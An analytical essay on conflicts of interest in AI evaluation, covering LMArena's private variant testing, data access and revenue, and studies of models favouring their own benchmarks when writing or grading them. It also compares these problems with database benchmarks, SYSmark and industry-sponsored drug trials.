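| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

These estimates are much closer to LMArena's figures than to those of its critics. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain from 50 tests with 3,000 votes at about 11 points. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of models. One passage of their paper gives the gain as about 100 points for ten variants, and another gives it as about 50 points for 20. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require a standard deviation of 65 points, six times the error after 1,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting LMArena's reply, objects that the result depends entirely on the variance the researchers chose.

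But even a small excess can matter on a crowded leaderboard. Singh and colleagues entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. A 17-point difference between identical models is ordinary chance variation at that sample size, but it was enough to move a model several places.

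The calculation changes if the models really differ. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on different benchmarks. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models in between. The gap is about twice its standard error, so at least part of it is probably real.

In such cases a lab gains both from luck and from finding a version that voters prefer. Suppose the true scores of ten versions have a standard deviation of 20 points and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 11. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of about 23 points, so the highest will be about 35 points above the average. About 27 of those points reflect a real difference and 8 are luck.

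LMArena argues that helping labs find their best model is part of a benchmark's job, and that luck disappears as new votes arrive after release. If a score is 17 points too high after 1,000 votes, then 2,000 fresh votes reduce the excess to about 6 points. New votes deal well with luck, but they don't remove the 27 points, which measure how well the chosen version pleases the leaderboard's users. As Willison points out, those users may prefer bulleted lists or answers of a certain length. A lab that can try ten versions gets this advantage over a lab that enters only one, even if its models are no more useful to customers.

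### Who received the users' prompts

Labs also gain data from the leaderboard. A lab that runs its own model for the site receives every prompt sent to that model. Developers whose models run on another company's servers can often get only public data, or up to 20% of the data involving their models on request. A lab collects more prompts when its models appear more often and when it enters more variants.

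Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. A single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of comparisons on its busiest day, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%.

LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard and accused the researchers of counting only a fraction of them. But the paper's two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also said it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience. That would favour large labs even if LMArena didn't intend it to, because they make many of the best models.

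Old prompts are useful because people keep asking similar questions. Of the prompts in a December 2024 sample, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. To estimate how much a lab might gain, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, varying only the share of training examples that came from the leaderboard. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the leaderboard, using GPT-4o as the judge.

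| Share of training data from the leaderboard | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's much-quoted gain of 112% is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%. It is large partly because the starting point was low, and the absolute gain is 26 percentage points. The flat MMLU scores suggest that the training improved the model's handling of this kind of prompt but not its knowledge.

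LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with the leaderboard's. But a correlation across models that did not train for a test may weaken once a model does. The experiment also lacks a control group trained on similar conversations from elsewhere, so some of the gain may come from ordinary chat data. It shows that the prompts can be valuable to a small model, but not that any lab trained on them or that a leading model would gain as much.

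### A critic that was also a competitor

Cohere, which led the study, sells language models and had several on the leaderboard. The Logic reported that its latest, Command A, ranked 19th when the paper came out. Singh and colleagues disclose that the company became interested in the subject in late 2024, when one of its open-weight models seemed to appear less often than proprietary ones. Other co-authors came from several universities and the Allen Institute for AI, which also develops models.

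LMArena replied that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere had never used private testing before this period, and that the four private Cohere models they counted were tested for their experiments. Part of Cohere's total therefore comes from the study itself.

The two sides also disagreed about whether smaller developers knew about private testing. LMArena published a policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and said that any developer could use it. But in its reply, LMArena promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that everyone could test multiple variants. This suggests that the existing version did not, so some smaller developers may not have known they could.

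Cohere's interest is a reason to check the paper's estimates, and some of them did need correcting. An early abstract described the 112% gain as one "on the arena distribution", which readers could take to mean the live leaderboard. The revised abstract names ArenaHard. LMArena had complained that the paper left out the margins of error for the identical models, and the revised version includes them. Singh and colleagues otherwise held to their findings. When *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in late 2025, its abstract still mentioned the 27 private models, though it attributed them to "one provider". They also repeated in their conference slides that 61.4% of the data went to proprietary models.

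### How the rules have changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. LMArena, renamed Arena in January 2026, has fully adopted only one, judging by the October 2026 version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena shares private results only with the lab |
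| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Labs may test multiple variants, "subject to our system's constraints" |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | Arena may retire models for various reasons, with no such balance |
| Show models in the way that best reduces uncertainty | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments for accuracy and user experience |
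| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

The list of retired models addressed a serious complaint. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, while LMArena's software listed only 47 as retired. Retiring models can distort the ranking when users' interests change. For example, a model that is good at Russian gets no credit for that if it stops appearing before Russian prompts become common.

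Arena also changed its rule on provisional scores. In its first reply, LMArena promised to mark a new model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the lab had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The current rule covers every model that a lab tested anonymously before release, but it requires only "enough fresh votes" rather than a specific number. Another rule directly addresses the problem with Llama 4. A lab that offers a model on the site before its general release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, and if they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.

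Willison had asked for the number of versions a lab tried before choosing one, but readers still cannot learn it. With that number, they could use the calculation above to estimate how much of a new model's lead might be luck. A lab has no reason to volunteer it, and under the current rules readers can infer little when a lab doesn't disclose it.

Outsiders may also have less data for checking the leaderboard. The mid-2025 version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised to publish all the votes behind the public ranking from July 2025, so that anyone could reproduce it. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated April, and the October version promise only "a fraction of the data collected from the platform". Neither repeats the explicit promise to release every vote, though the new wording may refer to all the site's data, including private conversations, rather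 than to the votes alone.

### Arena's income from the labs it ranks

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and its founders turned it into a company in April 2025. That September it started selling evaluations to labs and other businesses. Its annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) reached $30 million in December and $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Roof and Drew list OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among its customers in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* reports that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion by October 2026.

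Labs buy detailed information about how users respond to their models. The January 2026 press release *LMArena Raises $150 Million* says that OpenAI, Google and xAI use the company's evaluations to improve their models. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* compares the business to Nielsen, which measures television audiences and sells the results to broadcasters. Unlike broadcasters, Arena's customers can use the information to change what they enter in the next ranking. The product may therefore widen the data gap that Singh and colleagues described, this time between labs that pay and labs that do not.

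These sales cannot explain the unequal treatment described in the audit, because the audit covers a period that ended months before the first sale. They do create a conflict of interest now. Customers pay according to how much they use, so a large lab that disliked a change to the ranking could quickly cut its spending. But Arena also has an interest in keeping the public's trust, since labs would pay less for data from a leaderboard that nobody believed. It logs changes to its methods in its public *Leaderboard Changelog*. In an October 2026 entry, Arena describes a new way to measure how reliably models use the command line and acknowledges that many models' results shifted.

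A researcher could test whether the payments matter by comparing customers with non-customers before and after September 2025. If customers' models rose on Arena but not on other tests of user preference, favouritism or better use of purchased data could explain the difference. To distinguish between them, the researcher would need to know when each lab became a customer, and would need the complete votes to check whether Arena calculated the scores as it says it does. Arena funds academic research on evaluation, so some of the people best qualified to do this study may depend on Arena for money.

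### When a lab owns part of an evaluator

Ownership can create a longer-lasting tie than a contract for a single benchmark. Meta invested in Scale AI in June 2025 at a $29 billion valuation, according to Sacra. Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro, helped create Humanity's Last Exam, and ranks competing labs' models on its own leaderboards. The stake could give Meta access to secret test items, and it gives Scale AI a financial reason to want Meta to do well.

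Neither possibility is evidence of a biased result. A year after the investment, an OpenAI model led Scale AI's own SWE-bench Pro leaderboard, and OpenAI, which had recommended the benchmark, is unlikely to have believed that it favoured Meta. But a benchmark could still move Meta's models up several places without putting one first. A better check would compare how Meta's models rank on Scale AI's benchmarks and on unrelated tests of the same skills, before and after June 2025. Secret items would need particular attention, since they could give a part-owner the largest advantage over other labs.

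Arena has weaker ties of this kind through its investors. Khosla Ventures and Lightspeed Venture Partners led its October 2026 funding round. Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed has invested in Anthropic. A shared investor has less influence over an evaluator than a lab that owns part of it does, and these two investors would want different models to win.

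## Experiments on whether a test favours its author

Labs also use their own models to write test questions, discard unsuitable ones and grade the answers. Any of these steps could unintentionally tilt a benchmark towards or against its maker. Researchers can study each step by changing which model performs it and keeping everything else the same. Such experiments show how a bias arises and roughly how large it can get, but they do not measure how far any published in-house benchmark favours its lab. For example, models wrote most or all of the questions in the experiments on question writing, whereas human experts wrote the tasks in GDPval and LifeSciBench.

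### When a model writes the questions and the answer key

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write benchmarks and then take their own and one another's. Because the tests differed in difficulty, the researchers divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models. They then compared this relative score with the model's relative score on an established benchmark written by people:

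self-bias = relative score on own test − relative score on human-written test

Suppose a model scores 70% on the human-written test, where the average is also 70%, and 66% on its own test, where the average is 60%. Its relative score rises from 1.0 to 1.1, so its self-bias is 0.1, even though its raw score fell.

The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. On a test where the average model scores 70%, these would amount to about seven and four points. The human-written benchmarks were an imperfect baseline because some models had probably seen them in training. Those models looked worse than they should have on every model-written test, including their own.

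Most of the bias came from errors in the answer key. A model that gets a question wrong when writing the key tends to make the same mistake when it takes the test, and receives credit for it. To isolate this effect, Yuan and colleagues paired human-written questions with model-written keys. They attributed 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to wrong keys. Topics that suited the model accounted for 18% and 11%, and familiar wording for 15% and 9%. These shares are approximate, since the three effects add up to more than the total bias when measured separately. The researchers measured the effect of topics using OpenAI's o3-mini in place of human annotators.

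The researchers proposed a correction for each cause of self-bias. The models pool their lists of topics, reword one another's questions, and check their answer keys against the other models' answers. The researchers then combine the benchmarks into one, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the combined results. Across three tasks and two ways of generating questions, this reduced the average self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation with human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

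Combining the benchmarks accounted for most of the reduction in bias. In one mathematics experiment, the three corrections to individual questions reduced the bias only from 0.121 to 0.100, while combining the benchmarks with equal weights reduced it to 0.022. A lab that only corrected its own model's questions would therefore probably leave most of the bias in place, and would also need questions from other labs' models.

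### A test with an independent answer key

*SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) found no significant advantage for models on questions proposed by their own vendor's models. The benchmark tests whether models can tell if a version of a software package satisfies a stated requirement. In some systems, for example, version 1.0.5 does not satisfy ">1", because ">1" means 2.0.0 or later. Claude, GPT and Gemini models each proposed 60 of the 240 questions, and the remaining 60 came from official test suites. Chen and Liu discarded the models' proposed answers and kept only questions on which two independently written programs agreed.

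| Model | Own vendor's questions | Other vendors' questions | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.0% | 86.9% | +3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 84.4% | 81.7% | +2.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 79.4% | 74.7% | +4.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 74.4% | +10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.6% | 72.2% | +8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0% | 83.9% | −13.9 |

GPT-4.1's ten-point advantage was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.10), but Gemini's disadvantage was (p = 0.02). Even if authorship had no effect, six comparisons would have about an 11% chance of producing at least one p-value that low, assuming the comparisons are independent.

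Differences in question difficulty could also explain the table. If Gemini's questions were harder for every model, Gemini would do worse on its own set, and the other five models would do worse on the sets that included Gemini's questions. That would produce this pattern of five positive differences and one negative one. The relative scores in *SILENCER* correct for differences in difficulty, but this comparison does not. Comparing all six models on the Gemini-written questions alone would help test this explanation.

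The sample is also too small to rule out a moderate bias. With 60 questions in one group, 120 in the other and both scores near 80%, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about six points. An advantage must therefore reach about 12 points to be statistically significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point advantage, the researchers would need roughly 750 questions from the model's own vendor and 1,500 from others.

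The two studies are therefore compatible. SemVerBench's independent key removes what *SILENCER* found to be the main cause of self-bias. The effects of topic and wording that *SILENCER* measured would amount to only about one to four points at these scores, far too few for SemVerBench to detect. An independent key probably removes most of the author's advantage, but Chen and Liu's result can't show that it removes all of it.

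### Separating the writer from the grader

Many tasks have no single correct answer, so a model that writes the questions may also have to grade the answers. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) separated these two roles using machine translation. The study tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, mainly on translation into English from languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara.

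The researchers measured bias from writing the test by having each model produce 200 texts for all three models to translate, and a separate program scored the translations. They measured bias from grading by having the models judge translations of texts that people had written. In a third condition, the same model wrote the texts and graded the translations. The researchers defined bias as the difference between a model's rank on its own test and its average rank on the other models' tests.

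| Model | Places gained by writing the texts | Places gained by writing and grading |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

Half a place is a large effect in a ranking of only three models. When a model both wrote and graded a test, it came first on that test in every case, averaged over four languages.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. Adding the grader increased the bias for all three models, but the combined bias was not always larger than the bias from grading alone. GPT-4.1 gained 0.44 places when it graded human-written texts and 0.29 when it did both jobs. This comparison is rough because the averages may cover different languages. The evidence that the biases compound is clearest for Claude.

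The writing bias seems to come partly from repetitive text. More than a fifth of Gemini's texts in these languages repeated the same phrases many times, and models translated their own repetitive texts better than other models did. When the researchers used only the most varied quarter of Claude's texts, its advantage disappeared, but Gemini and GPT-4.1 kept most of theirs.

Translation from English showed much less bias, which suggests that the problem may be smaller for benchmarks written in English. An experiment with chat prompts supports this only in part. Gemini and Claude showed almost no bias on English prompts, but GPT-4.1 gained about 0.2 places in both English and Bemba. No human judged these translations. The study treats the other two models' rankings as the best available estimate of quality, but those models may have biases of their own.

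### When a model grades its own answers

More recent studies of grading alone have used larger panels. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) had 11 openly available models answer questions about images and then grade every model's answers against a reference answer. After accounting for each model's ability and each grader's leniency, they found that every model gained from grading itself, by 2.6 points on average and by 12.9 points for the smallest model. On a sample of 400 conversations, the majority verdict of the 11 graders matched human judgment 96.0% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the best single grader.

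Giving weaker models a larger bonus makes the models look closer in ability than they are. But larger models also show the bias. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, asked eight models to answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven did. For GPT-5.6 Sol the difference was 2.94 places. Its win rate implies that it gave its own answers an average rank of about 1.7 out of eight, while the other models gave them about 4.7.

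Hiding the models' names did not reduce the ranking bias, which was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. This suggests that graders respond to style or content rather than to the name. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower marks than the other graders did, but ranked them above 94% of competing answers. A lab could therefore find no inflated marks and still publish a biased ranking.

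A difference between graders does not prove that the model grading itself is wrong, and Ansari and colleagues had not finished checking the rankings with doctors. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, addressed this problem by using programming tasks with known correct results. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had. Such errors were uncommon, since its verdicts were right 97% of the time overall, but they show that clear, objective criteria are not enough to prevent self-preference.

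Pombal and colleagues also came closest to testing a published in-house benchmark. They used HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, in which a grader checks each answer against criteria written by people. After adjustment for its general leniency, GPT-5 scored itself about four points out of 100 higher than a panel of five models did. The Llama models showed no such preference for themselves. The researchers chose their own graders, so the four points do not estimate the error in OpenAI's published HealthBench scores. Some of the difference could also reflect better judgment by GPT-5, because there was no known correct answer for each criterion.

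A lab that wants to avoid suspicion can use human graders, as OpenAI did for GDPval's main results, or models from several labs, as Google did for its factual accuracy benchmark, FACTS Grounding. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) reports that models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average, so the benchmark averages several models' verdicts. Averaging three graders would reduce each one's advantage to roughly 1.1%, but a lab with no grader on the panel would get no advantage.

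A small panel of graders may still be biased enough to change a ranking. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of scientific tasks, used three graders, two of which were also under test. One of those two, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored its own work 0.83 points higher than the other graders' scores would justify, about twice the gap between first and second place on the leaderboard. It also ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, second of nine, while both other graders ranked it fourth. This could be a genuine disagreement about quality, but if it is bias, a lab cannot avoid the problem by having one of its models grade another.

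### Keeping only the questions one's own model fails

Developers often make a benchmark harder by discarding questions that a current model can answer. If a lab filters with only its own model, the remaining questions are the ones that model failed, which usually biases the results against the lab.

In an invented example, lab A's model solves 70 of 100 candidate questions and lab B's model solves 60. Both models solve 50 of the questions, only A's solves another 20, only B's solves another 10, and neither solves the last 20. Lab A then trains a successor that shares some of the old model's weaknesses.

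| Questions kept | A's current model | A's successor | B's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 70 | 76 | 60 |
| The 30 that A's current model failed | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| The 40 that B's model failed | 20 | 23 | 0 |

Lab A's successor model answers 16 more questions correctly than lab B's model on the full set, but fewer on the set filtered with A's current model. Filtering with B's model would instead give lab A a large advantage. Readers therefore need to know which models a developer used as filters. In practice, a model would probably score above zero on questions it had failed before, because its answers vary between attempts.

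Removing faulty questions can favour the lab instead. In its first SWE-bench audit, OpenAI looked for faults only among questions that its own model, o3, had failed. If a lab did this and then deleted the faulty questions, its model's score would rise more than the score of a rival model that had failed different questions.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested filtering with 18 models and four existing datasets. They removed questions that simple classifiers could answer using a given model's internal representations. When they filtered with the same base model being evaluated, all but the weakest models fell several places in the ranking, and none rose. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. The models were small by current standards, and labs usually filter by checking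 answers directly, so the effect may differ in size in current practice.

Filtering can also increase the share of faulty questions. Phang and colleagues found that stronger filters left more questions on which human annotators had disagreed. In the example above, if five of the 100 questions had wrong answer keys and A's model failed all five, the share of faulty questions would rise from 5% to 17% after filtering. Rivals would then lose points for correct answers too.

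OpenAI acknowledged this kind of bias when it launched FrontierScience, its benchmark of expert-written science questions. *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) says OpenAI discarded some tasks its internal models got right, so the company expected the test to be "somewhat biased against these models relative to others". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 still came first, with 77% on the short-answer questions against 76% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a difference of one question in 100. It also led on the research tasks with 25%.

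The filter makes this result more impressive than the scores alone suggest, but OpenAI also used GPT-5 to grade the answers. That could have helped GPT-5.2, especially on the research tasks, where the grader has to apply a detailed rubric. The published scores do not show which effect was larger. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) released 160 of the questions, including all 60 research tasks behind the reported scores, so outsiders can rerun the models and have human experts or other labs' models grade the answers. Only OpenAI can measure the filter's effect, because that requires the discarded tasks.

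## Precedents from computing, drug trials and technical standards

Database vendors, processor makers, drug companies and software firms helped write the tests for their own products decades before AI labs did. Outsiders accused many of them of slanting the results. Researchers have since measured some of these biases, and some of the remedies have been in use long enough to show whether they work.

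### How database vendors came to police one another

In the 1980s, businesses began using computers to process sales and bank transactions as they happened, and vendors competed to sell them the fastest systems. Many vendors advertised their results on TP1, an IBM test that simulated cash-machine transactions. The test left out the network and the people at the terminals, which inflated the speeds, and nobody supervised how vendors ran it. *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998) describes how the industry responded.

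In 1985 the database researcher Jim Gray and two dozen others proposed a better test, called DebitCredit. It covered the whole system and required vendors to publish the full cost, including five years of maintenance, and to complete 95% of transactions within a second. The test achieved little because nobody enforced these rules, and vendors often dropped the ones that hurt their results and advertised the scores anyway.

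In August 1988 the industry analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC). The vendors cooperated because they felt that their competitors' inflated claims were ruining everyone's credibility. The council published its first benchmark, TPC-A, in November 1989, and over the next four years it added a rule each time members found a new way around the existing ones.

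| Problem | Rule | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors left out inconvenient requirements | A common specification, and a public report with all the test data | 1989 |
| Rivals found faults in these reports but had nowhere to take them | A technical board investigates, and the council can strike out a result | 1990–1991 |
| Advertisements overstated valid results | A fair-use policy, with fines for major violations | 1991 |
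| Vendors could build features only for the test | A ban on "benchmark specials" | 1993 |
| Corrections came after the publicity | Certified auditors approve each result before publication | 1993 |

The last two rules followed a dispute over Oracle. In April 1993 a consulting firm, the Standish Group, accused the company of adding an option called discrete transactions to its database software solely to raise its TPC-A scores. Oracle replied that it had followed the written rules, which did not mention such features. Shanley thinks this defence had some merit, and the council never ruled on whether the option was a benchmark special.

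Instead, the council changed its rules. Since June 1994, Clause 0.2 has prohibited anything whose main purpose is to improve a TPC result "without any corresponding applicability to real-world applications and environments". Oracle chose not to test whether its option complied with the clause and withdrew all its results by October 1994. Arena's rule against entries like Meta's customised Llama 4 is narrower, because a lab can still tune a model for the leaderboard if it releases the same version.

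Shanley, who was on the council's staff at the time of writing, calls the auditing system very effective but does not say how many results the auditors rejected. Oracle's withdrawal is firmer evidence that the rules had some effect, but they did not end the gaming. The record on TPC-A rose from 33 transactions per second to 3,692, a 111-fold increase that Shanley considers too large to reflect real-world performance alone. Part of the increase came from vendors learning from one another how best to run the test. Journalists and customers also kept complaining about misleading advertisements.

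Companies still argued over what to measure after joining a common body. Those that sold servers and database software wanted a second benchmark, TPC-B, which again left out the network and terminals. They said it matched what their customers bought. Opponents said it would make systems look faster and cheaper than they were. The supporters won, and TPC-B appeared in August 1990. Vendors eventually published about 300 results on TPC-A and 130 on TPC-B, so a buyer could at least see which test a vendor had chosen.

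### AMD's complaint about SYSmark

A consortium can also produce a test that some of its members reject. SYSmark, a benchmark of office computers, comes from the Business Applications Performance Corporation (BAPCo), a non-profit whose members in 2011 included Intel, Microsoft, Dell and Hewlett-Packard. In June of that year the processor maker AMD refused to endorse SYSmark 2012 and left the consortium. *AMD Resigns from BAPCo Over SYSmark 2012 Concerns* (Walton, 2011) reproduces the statements from both sides.

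AMD mainly objected that SYSmark gave too much weight to tasks such as file compression and recognising text in scanned images, and too little to work that a graphics processor can speed up. AMD's chips were much better at graphics than Intel's. The benchmark also used Internet Explorer 8 and Firefox 3.6, although newer versions of both browsers already made more use of the graphics processor. AMD's marketing chief, quoted in APH Networks' *AMD Quits BAPCo over Disagreement with SYSmark 2012 Benchmark* (2011), claimed that misleading results had led governments to overspend by about $8 billion.

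BAPCo answered that every member had one vote, that AMD had supported over 80% of the development milestones, and that the consortium had accepted every proposal AMD made for SYSmark 2012. It also denied AMD's claim that it had threatened to expel the company, and accused AMD of breaking a confidentiality agreement.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because a company can approve four-fifths of the steps in building a benchmark and still lose the vote on the weightings, which may decide who comes first. Giving each member one vote doesn't protect those in the minority. The confidentiality agreement also made it harder for outsiders to learn what the members had disagreed about.

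AMD had an obvious interest in a test that favoured graphics, so its departure alone is weak evidence that the existing test was biased. Two other chip makers left at about the same time. VIA, which also made processors, said that the tests did not reflect real use, while Nvidia, which specialised in graphics processors, gave no reason. The most useful support for AMD came from CRN, a trade publication that sold no chips. *AMD to BAPCo* says that CRN's test centre agreed with AMD and had stopped using SYSmark years earlier, partly for the same reasons. But Walton points out that Intel's chips were very fast, and that nearly any computer of the time was good enough for most everyday tasks. The right weight for graphics depended on what buyers did with their computers, and neither side gave data on that in its statement.

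AMD's resignation did not solve the problem either. It distanced the company from the benchmark but left Intel as the only PC processor maker among the members BAPCo named in its reply. The database council had handled a similar disagreement by publishing both tests.

### Drug trials that favour their sponsors

In medicine, researchers can measure bias across hundreds of trials. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 42 reports of trials comparing newer antipsychotics, which doctors prescribe for schizophrenia. Drug companies had sponsored 33 of them. Two doctors read the abstracts of 30 sponsored trials with the drugs' names and doses hidden, and judged which drug each abstract favoured. Of the 30 abstracts, 27 (90%) favoured the sponsor's drug. Rival companies testing the same two drugs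 tended to reach opposite conclusions.

Larger studies have found the same tendency, though usually a weaker one. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices reported favourable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

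Lundh and colleagues could not explain this difference by the usual signs of poor research. Sponsored studies were no worse at randomising patients or following them up, and they were better at blinding (concealing who receives which treatment). A checklist of good practice would therefore have missed the bias. It could also miss bias in a benchmark that has expert authors, anonymous grading and a held-out set, but whose tasks suit one lab's model.

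Sponsored studies were also less likely than other studies to draw conclusions that matched their results (a ratio of 0.83). OpenAI similarly claimed more in its publicity for GDPval than in its paper.

*Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* (Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues, 2015) looked only at trials that compared treatments directly. It covered 319 such trials with at least 100 participants, drawn from a random half of the trials published in 2011. The new treatment succeeded in about 82% of industry-funded trials and 63% of the others. After adjustment for sample size and trial design, the odds ratio was 2.8 (1.6 to 4.7). Odds ratios can make a difference sound larger than it is, and here the success rate was about 1.3 times as high in industry-funded trials, close to Cochrane's figure.

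Companies did especially well in noninferiority trials, which test only whether a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. Flacco and colleagues found that 55 of 57 industry-funded noninferiority or equivalence trials succeeded. But Soonawala, Dekkers and colleagues (2016), in *Noninferiority is (too) common in noninferiority trials*, re-examined 175 older comparisons and found an 83% success rate, with no important difference between funders. So the design itself makes success likely whoever funds the trial, and a company can improve its chances just by choosing this easier test.

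### How a sponsor can gain without false data

Heres and colleagues also read the full reports to see how honest trials could favour their sponsors. The clearest examples involved doses. Later research found that risperidone worked best at about 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more side effects with no extra benefit. Its manufacturer's trials used 2 to 6 mg, while competitors' trials consistently used more, sometimes up to 12 mg. Trials involving olanzapine often capped it at 15 mg, although 20 mg was the most effective dose. An AI lab makes a comparable choice when it sets a rival model's tools, prompts and reasoning effort.

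Most of the other choices that can favour a drug's sponsor have a counterpart in benchmark design too.

| Choice in a drug trial | How it can help the sponsor | Counterpart in an AI benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | The rival's drug gets too little or too much | The rival's model runs with a poor harness or low reasoning effort |
| Speed of dose increases | In a short trial, the rival's drug reaches its full dose late | A time limit cuts off models that work slowly |
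| Comparator | The sponsor picks a weak competing drug | The chart omits the strongest rival or uses an old version |
| Endpoint | The trial measures weight gain, where the sponsor's drug is known to do well | The tasks test a skill in which the lab already leads |
| Patients | Some have already failed to respond to the rival's drug | The author keeps questions that the rival's model failed |
| Margin | A drug with just over 60% of the rival's effect counts as equivalent | Ties count towards "matching" a rival or a human expert |
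| Analysis | The report stresses whichever way of handling dropouts gives a significant result | The lab reports an average or pass@k, whichever looks better |

Heres and colleagues describe most of these problems as subtle and do not accuse the sponsors of intending to mislead. They also admit that proving a given dose changed a given result would require repeating the trial. One of their suggested remedies, which would transfer easily to AI, is for a company to ask its competitor to recommend the dose for the competitor's drug. OpenAI did something similar for GDPval when it ran Claude through Anthropic's own interface.

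Drug companies could also fund trials jointly with a competitor, so that each could object to an unfair design, but they rarely do. Of the 182 industry-funded trials that Flacco and colleagues examined, only three had two sponsors whose own drugs competed in the trial.

Publicly funded trials can still face disputes about their design. The US National Institutes of Health paid for CATIE, a large trial of five antipsychotics. According to MDedge's *Which antipsychotic do I choose next?*, 64% of patients on olanzapine stopped taking it within 18 months, compared with 74% to 82% of patients on the other drugs. But some critics attributed olanzapine's lead to its higher dose. MDedge's *CATIE's surprises* calculates that patients on ziprasidone received 30% less than the equivalent dose. Independent evaluators of AI models face the same difficulty because they still have to choose a harness.

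A sponsor's favourable result can also be correct. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants and found olanzapine more effective than four of its competitors, including risperidone and quetiapine. So olanzapine's manufacturer may have been right when it reported that its drug worked better than these four, even if its trials had flaws.

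### The same two drugs with different funders

Flacco and colleagues list four possible reasons for sponsors' success. Companies may run better trials, test only drugs they expect to do better, choose favourable designs, or leave bad results unpublished. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, separated some of these reasons by comparing trials that tested the same drugs but had different funders. Wyeth, for example, paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. It did better in only one of three trials with other funding.

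Across a large set of psychiatric trials, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. Sponsorship also raised its chance of being the most effective drug in the trial from 39% to about 67%. Companies' ability to choose better drugs cannot explain this, because the comparison was between the same drugs with and without sponsorship.

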